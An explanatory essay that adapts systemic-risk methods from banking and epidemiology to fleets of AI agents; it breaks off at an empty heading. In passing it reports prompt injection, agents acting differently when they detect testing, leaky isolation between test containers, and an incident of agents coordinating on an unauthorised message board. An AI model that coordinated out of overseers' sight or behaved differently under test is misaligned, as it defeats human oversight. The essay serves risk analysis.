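# Systemic-risk methods from finance and epidemiology applied to structural AI risk

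## What systemic risk is, and why its methods are being applied to AI

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, as distinct from the risk that one of its members fails. Suppose a company runs a thousand AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions over many steps with limited human review, and each agent fails on 1% of days. If the agents fail independently, about ten are down on a given day, and on most days the number is between four and sixteen. Staff can plan for that because the roughly 990 working agents can take over. If all thousand instead fail together on one day in a hundred, each agent's failure rate is still 1% and the average is still ten failures a day, but on that one day no agent is left to take over the work.

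Central banks study the harm that can arise because banks depend on and affect one another, even when each bank looks safe alone. Epidemiologists study something close to this among people. Their tools include maps of dependency, measures of joint failure, models of spread, and stress tests, which estimate what a severe but plausible scenario would do to an institution or a system. Economists and AI researchers now propose applying the same tools to populations of AI agents.

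Failures can cluster for two basic reasons: common exposure and contagion. In common exposure, many members of a system depend on the same thing, so one fault hits them all at once. For example, the faulty software update that the security firm CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 brought down millions of Windows devices, which did not have to be connected to one another to fail together. In contagion, failure passes from one member to another through a link between them, as when a bank defaults on its loans and the loss sinks the bank that lent to it. The two can overlap. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) describes a hub-and-spoke network in which the spokes have no dealings with each other but trouble at the hub still reaches all of them, so the hub is both a link and a common exposure.

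### Why checking banks one by one was not enough

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly practised microprudential supervision, which aims at the safety of individual institutions, rather than macroprudential supervision, which aims at the safety of the whole system. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, *Nature*, 2011) explains how the two approaches lead to different capital requirements. A microprudential regulator sets them so that each bank has the same small chance of failing, say 0.1%, while a macroprudential regulator requires more capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage to others because of their size or connections.

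In the years before the crisis, banks diversified. They bought similar bundles of loans, borrowed in the same wholesale markets and used the same kind of risk model. Each step made sense for the individual bank, but together the steps made the banks alike and more entangled. Haldane and May estimate that claims within the financial sector accounted for perhaps two-thirds of balance-sheet growth over recent decades. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the damage spread well beyond its creditors. Banks called in or shortened their loans to each other, and the banks that lost this funding did the same in turn. May and Arinaminpathy (2009) note in *Systemic risk* that strategies for managing risk in individual banks had grown more and more complex without matching attention to the system.

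Haldane and May use a toy model to show how each bank can become safer while the system becomes more fragile. The model has N banks and N kinds of asset whose values move independently. Each asset has a small probability ε of falling so far that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If every bank holds a different asset, each bank fails with probability ε, and all N fail together with probability ε^N. If every bank instead spreads its money evenly over all N assets, the banks are identical, so either all of them fail or none does, and the probability that they fail is N^N ε^N / N!.

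With five banks and ε = 0.1, diversification cuts each bank's chance of failure from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 3,840. Anyone supervising a single bank would welcome this. But the chance that all five fail together rises about 26-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to the same 1 in 3,840.

Bank failures are far rarer in the diversified world, so diversification is a bad trade in this example only if losing five banks at once is enormously more harmful than losing them at different times. In banking it plausibly is, because when failures are spread out, the surviving banks can absorb the losses and go on lending. For AI agents, it depends on the job. A thousand agents that draft marketing copy can all stop for a day without much harm, but the same outage would probably do serious harm if the agents settled payments.

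### What finance borrowed from ecology and epidemiology

Economists developed this view with help from other fields. In May 2006 the New York Fed and the National Academy of Sciences brought more than 100 experts from 22 countries to a conference, "New Directions for Understanding Systemic Risk", to look for parallels in ecology, engineering and other sciences. According to the New York Fed's conference volume, one discipline can learn from another by adapting a method or by reasoning from analogy. Researchers adapted a method when they applied network theory to Fedwire, the system American banks use to pay each other. The distinction matters for AI because an analogy can persuade people without meeting any of the checkable conditions that a method requires.

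*Ecology for bankers*, published in *Nature* in February 2008, seven months before Lehman failed, brought the conference's ideas to a wider scientific audience. May, Levin and Sugihara compared bank supervision to fisheries science, which had managed each species separately for half a century. After some major fisheries collapsed, the field began to take the surrounding ecosystem into account. They also drew on the control of forest fires and epidemics. Cutting firebreaks and vaccinating superspreaders (the few people who would infect many others) both work by breaking up the network through which fire or disease spreads. But May and colleagues warned that cutting a financial network in the wrong place can stop money from reaching the banks that need it and make a crisis worse.

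In 1972 May examined random assemblies of many species, each of which would have been stable alone, and found that more links made an assembly less stable. Ecologists in the 1960s had commonly held the opposite about food webs. If m is the average number of links per species and α is the average strength of a link, the assembly becomes unstable once mα² exceeds 1, which can happen without a change in any single species.

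Haldane and May added the epidemiologists' superspreaders to this ecology, and argued that the most connected banks should hold the largest buffers. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* reports that the physicist Neil Johnson objected in the same issue of *Nature* that a toy model needs rigorous statistical validation before it is used for policy, and compared the proposal to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux thought banking research had to use what other fields knew about networks. The two positions are compatible, because Haldane and May themselves called their models deliberately oversimplified, and such a model can establish that a mechanism is possible without establishing how often or how strongly it operates.

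May and colleagues had already repeated a more awkward difficulty raised in the conference report. Unlike the odds of a once-in-a-century storm, the odds of a bank run change with the number of people who expect one.

### Structural risk from AI

Structural AI risk is harm that comes from interactions among many AI systems, firms and people, rather than from a single faulty or misused system. The idea goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that analysts were sorting AI risks too neatly into misuse, where a person does something harmful with the technology, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In both cases, the analyst looks at the last step in a causal chain and asks how one person or engineer could have acted differently. The structural perspective starts from situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would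 barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

An apparent accident can have structural causes. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. At the time, Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

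Structural risk includes more than a bank supervisor's methods can address. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main examples is nuclear deterrence, which AI might weaken by making hidden missiles easier to find, and counting joint failures will reveal little about that. The category's boundaries are also unclear, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes. The borrowed methods work best on a population of similar, linked members whose failures can be counted. Two kinds of failure in AI populations fit that description.

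Failures are correlated when members of a system fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated market with a single asset, whose true value the experimenters set. When the trading agents read mixed, generic market commentary, every order they placed pushed the price towards the true value. The experimenters then gave every agent, in every round, eight comments which agreed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Once agents made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value reached five to seven times its baseline. The set-up favours this result somewhat, because the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure and each simulated market contained only one model family. With good information, more agents made the price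 more accurate, so similarity did no harm by itself. It did harm when all the agents shared a mistake, because nobody was left to trade against it.

A flaw in a widely used model is an ordinary accident with an obvious culprit. But it reaches a thousand deployments on one morning partly because of a thousand separate decisions to use that model. Each decision was reasonable, and replacing any one of the thousand agents would change almost nothing.

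A delegation cascade is an error that spreads as agents hand tasks, plans or results to other agents. Suppose an agent planning a data migration writes down the wrong cut-off date. A second agent writes code to match the plan, and a third checks the code against the plan and approves it. The wrong records are lost even though the second and third agents did their jobs correctly.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, measured a simple chain of this sort. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite each of 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how many factual questions about the original the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these figures don't describe current models, but small losses still compound in the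 same way. Spread evenly over eight steps, the decline is about 6% a step, which a reviewer of any single rewrite might well let through.

### Why tests of single models miss both

Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. Testing one system almost by definition can't reveal correlated failure, because correlation is a property of pairs and groups. In the example of the thousand agents, a tester who examines one agent for a year finds a 1% failure rate whether the other 999 fail separately or all together, and more careful testing only makes that estimate more precise. In a delegation cascade, the damage depends on what the next agent does with a flawed result, which a test of the first agent alone doesn't show.

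Hammond and colleagues expect both problems to grow. Agents are easy to copy, so their networks can be larger than networks of people. They can also be faster and more densely connected. Few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, so many agents are likely to run on a handful of similar models.

### Who proposes the transfer, and the main doubt about it

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their December 2025 report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system. They used a grid to mark which features of AI could worsen each of five known sources of systemic risk in finance, including common exposure and interconnectedness. The uniformity of models could worsen four of the five. If many institutions rely on the same model, they note, one flaw or corrupt data update could make them fail simultaneously,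 and the tables of interbank loans used in traditional stress tests capture that risk poorly. The grid records expert judgement about which connections exist, but not how strong they are. It also concerns AI within finance, where supervisors already have powers and data.

Nagaraj and Lee's *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (August 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for any population of agents that share a model, whether the agents write code, sort patients or trade. The two, Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argue that part of the risk from a shared model remains no matter how many agents are added, though their numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

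They also acknowledge where the comparison fails. In a bank's credit model, losses depend mainly on the state of the economy, and a recession does not change course because a bank has improved its model. For an AI agent, they argue, the main driver of extreme losses is an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Attackers study the defences, so past attacks don't show how severe future ones could be. An agent that can tell when it is being tested may also behave differently in tests than in actual use. The central doubt about applying these methods to AI is that AI agents adapt to each other, to attackers and to tests, while much of the borrowed mathematics assumes that the members of a system don't adapt. The organisers of the 2006 conference chose not to emphasise deliberate attacks because they thought this would downplay the many ways in which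 systemic risk arises while the financial system is operating normally. They added that an analysis of attacks could build on the conference's ideas but would require further considerations and tools.

How deep the difference goes is debatable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) draws it very sharply, claiming that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional and that existing macroprudential instruments address human failure rather than failures that emerge between agents. The claim about humans is too strong. The banks of 2007 resembled each other without planning to, and depositors and lenders have always reacted to one another's fears. Supervisors therefore have some practice with members that adapt, though not with members that run as thousands of copies or recognise when they are being examined. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov,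 2025) also cautions that the pattern of interactions behind a financial collapse may occur in no other field, whereas epidemics and computer viruses do seem to share one. If that is right, some methods will carry over much better than others, and each needs to be assessed separately.

Anyone assessing a population of agents must first map which agents depend on which and measure how often they fail together. The assessor then models how losses, errors and infections pass along those links, and stress-tests the whole system. The remaining steps are to check the models against scarce data, find out which results hold once the agents adapt, and choose safeguards.

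## Mapping who depends on whom

Anyone drawing a dependency map must first decide what counts as a member, a link and a system failure. Each decision can change which dependency looks most dangerous.

Suppose a company has 100 agents. Sixty draft documents using model A, while thirty check invoices and ten release payments using model B. If the company defines system failure as more than half of its agents stopping, only an outage of model A qualifies. If it defines failure as a day on which no supplier gets paid, only an outage of model B does. A map that links agents only by the messages they exchange would show the sixty drafting agents as unconnected, because they never write to each other, and wouldn't show that one fault can stop them all. If both models run in the same data centre, a fault there causes both kinds of failure, but the map will show this only if it includes data centres.

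It also matters where the map ends. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, limit their guidance to agents that a single organisation configures and deploys, such as a personnel agent that passes new hires on to the agents that set up computer access and payroll. This limit makes mapping feasible because one owner can list everything, but it leaves out the agents of suppliers, customers and competitors. Cecchetti and colleagues give a reason to include more than one sector. If an AI system running a power grid or telecom network failed, it could paralyse digital payments and quickly cause a financial crisis, so a map of finance also needs to cover the infrastructure that finance depends on. It is probably safest to choose the event first and trace backwards from it to whatever would have to fail.

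### How supervisors score banks

International regulators have settled these choices for the largest banks. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a standard that national supervisors apply, defines the member as a whole banking group and the system as the global economy. The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail, so a very safe bank can score very high.

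The score is based on 13 indicators in five groups, each worth 20%: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, complexity, and substitutability (how hard it would be for others to take over services such as payments). For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. They average the indicators within each group, with slightly uneven weights and a cap of 500 points for substitutability, and then average the five groups. A bank that scores above 130 counts as globally systemic and has to hold extra capital. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, publishes the result, and its *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) contains 29 banks.

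The Committee scores interconnectedness separately from size because they do harm in different ways. A large bank is hard to replace, and its failure damages confidence. A connected bank passes its distress on through contracts with other financial firms. Supervisors measure these connections by the bank's lending to those firms, its borrowing from them and the securities it has issued. Suppose two equally large banks each hold 1% of the sample's total exposures, which gives both 100 points for size, and each gets 80 points in the three remaining groups. One lends mostly to households and gets 20 points for interconnectedness, while the other deals mostly with banks and gets 400. Their overall scores are 72 and 148, so only the second is systemic.

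The interconnectedness group adds up amounts without mapping the network of counterparties, so a bank that has lent everything to one counterparty gets the same score as a bank that has spread the same sum over fifty. The scores are also shares of a total, so if every bank in the sample doubled its lending to other banks, no score would change even though the system would be far more interconnected. Some banks were also shrinking their balance sheets for the reporting date to lower their scores, so in 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures.

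A similar score for AI providers would be easy to design. It could measure size by a provider's share of all agent activity, and substitutability by the time its customers would need to move to another model. The Committee's decision to leave out the probability of failure would also suit AI, because the most reliable model is likely to attract the most users and so do the most damage when it fails. But the data is missing. Banks in the sample have to report their indicators to supervisors, and no AI developer has a comparable duty.

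### Estimating links that nobody recorded

Even in banking, supervisors often know the total each bank has lent to and borrowed from other banks, but not who lent to whom. With 20 banks, there are 380 possible lending relationships and only 40 known totals. The usual way to fill the gap, maximum entropy, spreads the lending as evenly as the totals allow. Ignoring the constraint that a bank can't lend to itself, the estimated loan from bank i to bank j is aᵢ × lⱼ / T, where aᵢ is the total that i has lent, lⱼ is the total that j has borrowed and T is all lending between banks.

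Assuming that loans are spread evenly can greatly understate or overstate the danger. Suppose banks A and B have each lent 10, and banks C and D have each borrowed 10. Maximum entropy gives four loans of 5, one from each lender to each borrower. But A may have lent all 10 to C, and B all 10 to D. If C fails and repays nothing, A and B each lose 5 in the estimated network, but in the real one A loses 10 and B loses nothing. If each lender can absorb a loss of 6, the estimate predicts that both survive, but A fails. If each can absorb only 4, the estimate predicts that both fail, but only A does.

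*Filling in the Blanks* (Anand, Craig and von Peter, 2015) constructs a network with as few links as the banks' total lending and borrowing plausibly allow, the opposite extreme from maximum entropy. Compared with the actual network of lending between German banks, the sparse network overestimated the spread of failure and the maximum-entropy network underestimated it. An analyst without data on individual loans can simulate failures on both networks and report the range of results.

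That practice would suit AI, but the formula wouldn't transfer easily. It relies on every loan being one bank's asset and another bank's debt, so the two sides have to add up. Bills for AI use provide a rough equivalent of those totals, but companies rarely publish them, and the volume of traffic is a poor guide to harm. An agent may read a shared file only once a year, but one bad instruction in it can do more damage than a million routine messages.

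### Registers of critical suppliers

European supervisors can use actual contracts to map financial firms' dependence on technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets started from these registers when they drew up their first list of critical suppliers. The list, published in November 2025, has 19 suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud, data centre and network companies, and sellers of technology made specifically for finance.

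Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the Dora third-party list. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 thought specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The criteria include a supplier's role in essential financial activities and the availability of alternatives, so they resemble the Basel score more than a ranking by revenue. Listed suppliers must accept inspections and requests for information, but how much control this gives regulators is uncertain. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

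A register of contracts also misses indirect dependencies, which matter a great deal for AI. A bank may buy a customer-service assistant from a software firm that rents a model from a developer with whom the bank has no contract. Ten banks with ten different software suppliers can therefore depend on one model. Business Quarter notes that financial firms have to take such dependencies into account, but a firm can do this only if its supplier discloses which model it uses and tells the firm when that changes.

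The incident records are less alarming than the concentration might suggest. DORA's first annual incident report attributes a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The European Central Bank (ECB) attributes about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to them (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). The two figures count different kinds of incident, but in both, most incidents start somewhere other than a supplier. The ECB adds that no cyber incident has so far become systemic in the euro area's banking system. This is somewhat reassuring, but a short record of separate incidents is weak evidence about the risk of a rare incident that hits many institutions at once.

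### What the AI Act measures instead

In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" instead means risk that comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and can spread widely. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

Training compute is a rough measure of what a model can do, not of who relies on it. The Act's presumption would apply to a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations even if its developer kept it almost unused in a laboratory, while a model trained with a quarter as much could be used in the invoice software of every company in Europe and still fall below the threshold. The threshold suits the Act's purpose of identifying models whose capabilities might do great harm. Regulators can also know a model's training compute before release, when it has no users and so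 no connections to count.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, including how many businesses use it. The Act treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact on the market. This criterion comes closer to counting the links between a model and the businesses that use it, but it doesn't distinguish a business that could switch models in an afternoon from one that would have to close without the model.

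### Five layers and the data for each

A usable map of AI dependence has at least five layers: the base model, the cloud that runs it, the tools and data that agents share, the messages between agents, and the people or systems that would take over if the agents stopped.

Dependence on cloud providers is the best documented, largely thanks to the DORA registers. In 13 workshops with banks on AI for credit scoring and fraud detection, the ECB found that most of the banks used models they had built in-house but tended to host them with outside cloud providers. Different banks' models can therefore still fail at the same time if they share a provider. These models were mostly built for specific tasks. Banks are less likely to build the large general models that run most agents, so for agents they probably depend on a few model providers as well.

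Data on base models are much thinner. Developers know who uses which model but publish only selected figures. The FSB has surveyed its members and proposed indicators that authorities could use to track AI adoption and related vulnerabilities. Supervisors have also begun questioning banks directly about AI agents and models built in China, according to a Reuters report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*. General surveys help little. About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, but that figure doesn't show which model they used or for what. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that ECB researchers also warned that surveys from different sources aren't directly comparable, because their definitions, populations and questions differ.

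For shared tools and data, public registries list software packages and connectors that agents can use, but not which working agents depend on them. Messages between agents leave logs inside each company. The kind of organisation Reid and colleagues have in mind could use these logs to reconstruct its own network, but nobody collects them across companies.

Human fallback may be the least documented layer. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that supervisors have asked banks what they would do if a cloud provider or data centre became unavailable at short notice. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports that in November 2026 the ECB recommended that financial firms map their AI and cloud dependencies and arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions. An entry marked "backup" can still be misleading, because a second model may run in the same data centre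 as the first, and staff who checked invoices by hand three years ago may have left or lost the skill.

### Links that nobody drew

Agents may also have connections that nobody intended. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the systems that developers use to test agents, where separation matters a great deal. In a typical test, many copies of an agent work on separate tasks at the same time, each in its own container (a walled-off software environment). The researchers examined 14 such deployments across 15 public code repositories, covering agents that write code, browse the web or operate phones. They read the configuration files and ran five experiments of their own.

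In one widely used coding set-up, two containers started with default settings shared a network. The researchers placed three newly generated markers in one and read all three from the other. Elsewhere, two attempts at the same task shared a workspace during scoring, so one could overwrite the other's files. Some web-browsing tests reused the same accounts and application across runs, so one run could leave something behind for another even if they never ran at the same time. Other deployments were properly separated. One gave each project its own network, and an attempt to read across networks failed. Another switched off networking in the container.

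These are possible links, and the audit found no agent using one. In the network experiment, the researchers supplied the address of the other container, and no AI model took part. The 14 chosen cases also don't give a rate for the industry. In the epidemic model that Wu and colleagues build on the audit, a link counts only once an agent has taken in something that another produced. But the audit does show that a diagram of intended connections is not enough to identify possible links, and neither is the name of a test, because the same test can be sealed or open depending on how someone installed it.

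In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI agents working on separate tasks had been using an unauthorised message board to exchange information and coordinate. Wu and colleagues cite an outside investigation that counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. A map based on the agents' assigned tasks would have shown them as unconnected.

Missed links also distort statistics. A developer might run an agent a thousand times and treat the runs as independent. If the runs share a workspace or network, failures can cluster, and the developer may blame the model for a pattern that the test setup caused.

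### Dependence that builds up slowly

A map shows who depends on whom at a single date. Some of the worst financial crises followed years in which each annual change looked modest, and bank supervisors track such gradual build-ups with a separate indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap. The gap is total credit to households and non-financial companies, as a percentage of GDP, minus its long-run trend, which statisticians calculate using only data available up to that point. If credit stands at 160% of GDP and the trend at 154%, the gap is 6 percentage points. Under the Basel guidance, a gap above 2 points suggests that banks should start building an extra buffer of capital. The suggested buffer reaches its maximum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points, so a gap of 6 implies 1.25%.

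In *Evaluating Early Warning Indicators of Banking Crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2014) found that the credit-to-GDP gap performed best of the measures they compared at longer horizons, while the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt worked better shortly before a crisis. But Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) showed for the United States that later revisions to the gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because new data change the estimate of the past trend from which the gap is measured.

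Measures of use are the obvious candidates for AI's counterpart to credit. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, the share of task-oriented conversations in which users handed a task to the AI rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, according to the ECB research that EconoTimes describes. But rising use may be healthy, just as rising credit is when incomes keep pace. The counterpart to GDP would have to be the capacity to do without AI. A company that delegates 80% of its invoice checks to AI and could take back 75% within a day has a shortfall of 5 percentage points. A company that delegates 40% and could take back only 5% within a day has a shortfall of 35 points, although it uses AI half as much.

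Subtracting a trend causes a worse problem. The credit gap detects growth that is unusually fast by a country's own past standards. If dependence on AI rose by a steady 3 points a year for twenty years, the trend would rise with it and the gap would stay near zero, even though dependence had increased by 60 points. For AI, the level of dependence probably matters more than its departure from trend, but using the level requires a threshold. Economists could set thresholds for the credit gap by testing it against dated banking crises, and no comparable record exists for excessive dependence on AI.

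*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to people, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Each company or government that hands over a task may be acting sensibly, and those that hold back lose out to competitors. Losses of human influence also reinforce each other, since firms that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this process could end with people permanently losing influence over the future.

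One comparison is with states that live on oil revenue. These states depend less on their citizens' taxes, and some political scientists think this makes them less accountable. The comparison supports the mechanism but doesn't show that less dependence always leads to less accountability. Norway has a great deal of oil and a responsive government, perhaps because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil.

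A warning indicator is hard to build because no agreed event marks the failure. A bank run has a date, but in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, output could keep growing and elections could still take place while people's influence over both declined. They propose tracking quantities such as AI's share of GDP, separately from the shares of labour and capital, which would at least show the direction of change. A company can define failure for itself as a concrete event, such as being unable to pay its suppliers for a day without its AI agents. A society has no equivalent, because people would disagree about whether a given transfer of decisions to AI was a loss at all, and they could still be disagreeing when it had become too hard to reverse.

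## Measuring how often AI systems fail together

A dependency map can show that a thousand agents run on one model, but not how many of them will fail on the same day, because that depends on the fault. An outage stops all thousand, while a flaw in how the model reads dates may affect only the agents handling dates. Banks have the same problem with loans. Two companies are more likely, though not certain, to default together if they are in the same economy, and a bank needs to know how much more likely.

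### A shared factor and a threshold

Banks' standard answer is a model that Oldrich Vasicek first worked out in 1987. As Vasicek (2002) explains in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, a borrower defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes, and the value of those assets depends partly on the economy and partly on the borrower's own luck. For AI agents, the assets become a kind of health score:

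Xᵢ = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

Here Y is a factor that all agents share, such as the condition of the base model, and Zᵢ is a random factor specific to agent i. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The correlation between any two agents' scores is ρ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is called latent because nobody observes the scores. An agent fails when its score drops below a threshold c, which the analyst sets to match the agent's overall failure rate. For a rate of 1%, c is −2.33.

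Once Y is fixed, only the agents' own luck still varies, so their failures are independent. In a very large fleet, the share that fails is then almost exactly each agent's chance of failing at that value of Y:

p(Y) = Φ((c − √ρ × Y) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw comes out below x. On the worst day in a thousand, Y is −3.09. With ρ = 0.3, the top of the fraction is −2.33 + 0.55 × 3.09, or about −0.63. Dividing by 0.84 gives −0.76, and Φ(−0.76) is about 0.22, so 22% of the fleet fails at once. With ρ = 0.7 the same steps give 68%.

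| Latent correlation | Median day | Worst day in 100 | Worst day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.27% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 0.001% | 24% | 68% |

The average failure rate is 1% in every row, but as the correlation rises, the median day has fewer failures and the worst days have more. On a typical day, none of a thousand agents with a latent correlation of 0.7 will fail. Someone who watched them for a month would probably think them much safer than a thousand independent agents, about ten of which fail each day.

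The percentages assume a very large fleet. With a thousand independent agents, chance alone raises the share failing on the worst day in a thousand to about 2%. Vasicek's correction for small portfolios replaces ρ with ρ + (1 − ρ)/n when there are n equal members. Ten agents with a latent correlation of 0.3 therefore behave roughly as if their correlation were 0.37, which raises the share failing on the worst day from 22% to 29%. A fleet in which a few agents handle most of the work needs a similar correction, however many agents it has in total.

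Bank regulators rely heavily on this model. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes how banks estimate each borrower's average chance of default, and how a formula based on Vasicek's converts it into the chance of default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. Banks must hold enough capital to survive such a year. The Committee chose a model with only one shared factor because the capital for a loan then doesn't depend on what else the bank holds, which keeps the rules simple enough to apply in many countries. The formula therefore ignores concentration. The Committee calibrated it to well-diversified banks and left supervisors to deal with the others case by case. An assessor of AI agents can't ignore concentration, because the agents' concentration on one model is the main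 thing to measure.

Vasicek tested the formula against simulated losses on a real bank's portfolio of 479 loans. The simulation used fourteen shared factors, and the formula fitted the largest losses reasonably well. This gives some support for using a single factor to represent a base model, a cloud provider and a shared tool together. But because the losses were simulated, the test shows only that the simple model can approximate a more complicated one.

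A smooth factor may also fit AI failures poorly. Recessions vary in severity, so banks can learn about ρ from the mild ones. A model outage or a botched update is closer to all-or-nothing. A fleet may go from ten failures a day to a thousand with no intermediate days, and then its ordinary records contain almost no information about days with a thousand.

### Correlated scores are not correlated failures

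Failure logs record only whether each agent failed, not its health score. When the model holds, the correlation r between two agents' failure records is always lower than the latent correlation ρ, and much lower when failures are rare. A ρ of 0.7 produces an r of about 0.49 if each agent fails half the time, but only about 0.26 if each fails 1% of the time.

Confusing the latent correlation with the correlation between failures can lead an assessor to badly underestimate how many agents will fail together. In one of Vasicek's examples, each loan has a 1% chance of default and the latent correlation is 0.4. The standard deviation he reports for the portfolio's losses implies a correlation between defaults of only about 0.08. An assessor who found the same 1% failure rate and 0.08 correlation in an AI fleet's logs, and used 0.08 as ρ in the formula, would expect 6.5% of the agents to fail on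 the worst day in a thousand, when the correct figure is about 32%.

Failure correlation is, however, the right input for a simpler measure, the effective number of independent agents. If each of N agents makes errors with variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the average of their errors has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The average over n independent agents would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

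n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If a company asks ten agents with r = 0.68 the same question and averages their answers, the ten count as 10/7.12, or about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more such agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.47.

The effective number describes how much averaging reduces ordinary noise, but it can give badly wrong estimates for extreme days. It treats a thousand agents with a 1% failure rate and a failure correlation of 0.08 as equivalent to about twelve independent ones. On the worst day in a thousand, two of twelve independent agents would fail, or 17%, compared with 32% of the thousand agents in Vasicek's model.

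### Measuring losses in bad states

A correlation gives ordinary days the same weight as terrible ones. Since the 2008 crisis, economists have developed measures that focus on bad states. They build on value at risk, the loss that a bank or a system will exceed only with some small probability, such as 1%. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, estimate the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in distress, and subtract the system's value at risk when the same bank is in its median state. They call the difference ΔCoVaR. If the two values are 7% and 4%, ΔCoVaR is 3 percentage points.

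Two banks with the same value at risk can have very different ΔCoVaRs, so ΔCoVaR adds information that a bank's own accounts don't show. A high ΔCoVaR doesn't establish that the bank causes the damage, since a bank that merely suffers from the same shocks as everyone else will also score high. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that size, leverage, reliance on short-term funding for long-term assets, and booms in asset prices all helped predict ΔCoVaR. A forecast made before the crisis, with data from the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that materialised in 2007–2009.

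SRISK instead estimates how much capital a bank would lack if the whole market fell sharply. For example, if a bank has debts of 95 and shares worth 10, and its shares lose 60% of their value in a crisis, it is left with equity of 4 and assets of 99. If it needs equity equal to 8% of its assets to keep operating normally, it needs about 7.9, so its SRISK is about 3.9. The sum of all banks' shortfalls shows roughly how much capital governments or investors would have to provide.

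Both measures depend on market prices, and AI agents have nothing equivalent. A bank's share price reflects what investors think might happen, and it moves every trading day, including the many days when no bank fails. That gives economists thousands of observations of near misses. A listed AI developer's share price reflects expected profits, and it might hardly move after an outage that halted hospital paperwork for a morning.

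An assessor can still borrow the form of ΔCoVaR by comparing the share of all other agents that fail on the worst 1% of days for agents on model A with the share that fail on A's median days. But a year of daily logs contains only three or four of those worst days, so researchers have turned to the answers that AI models give to test questions, which are plentiful and easy to collect.

### What tests of AI models have found

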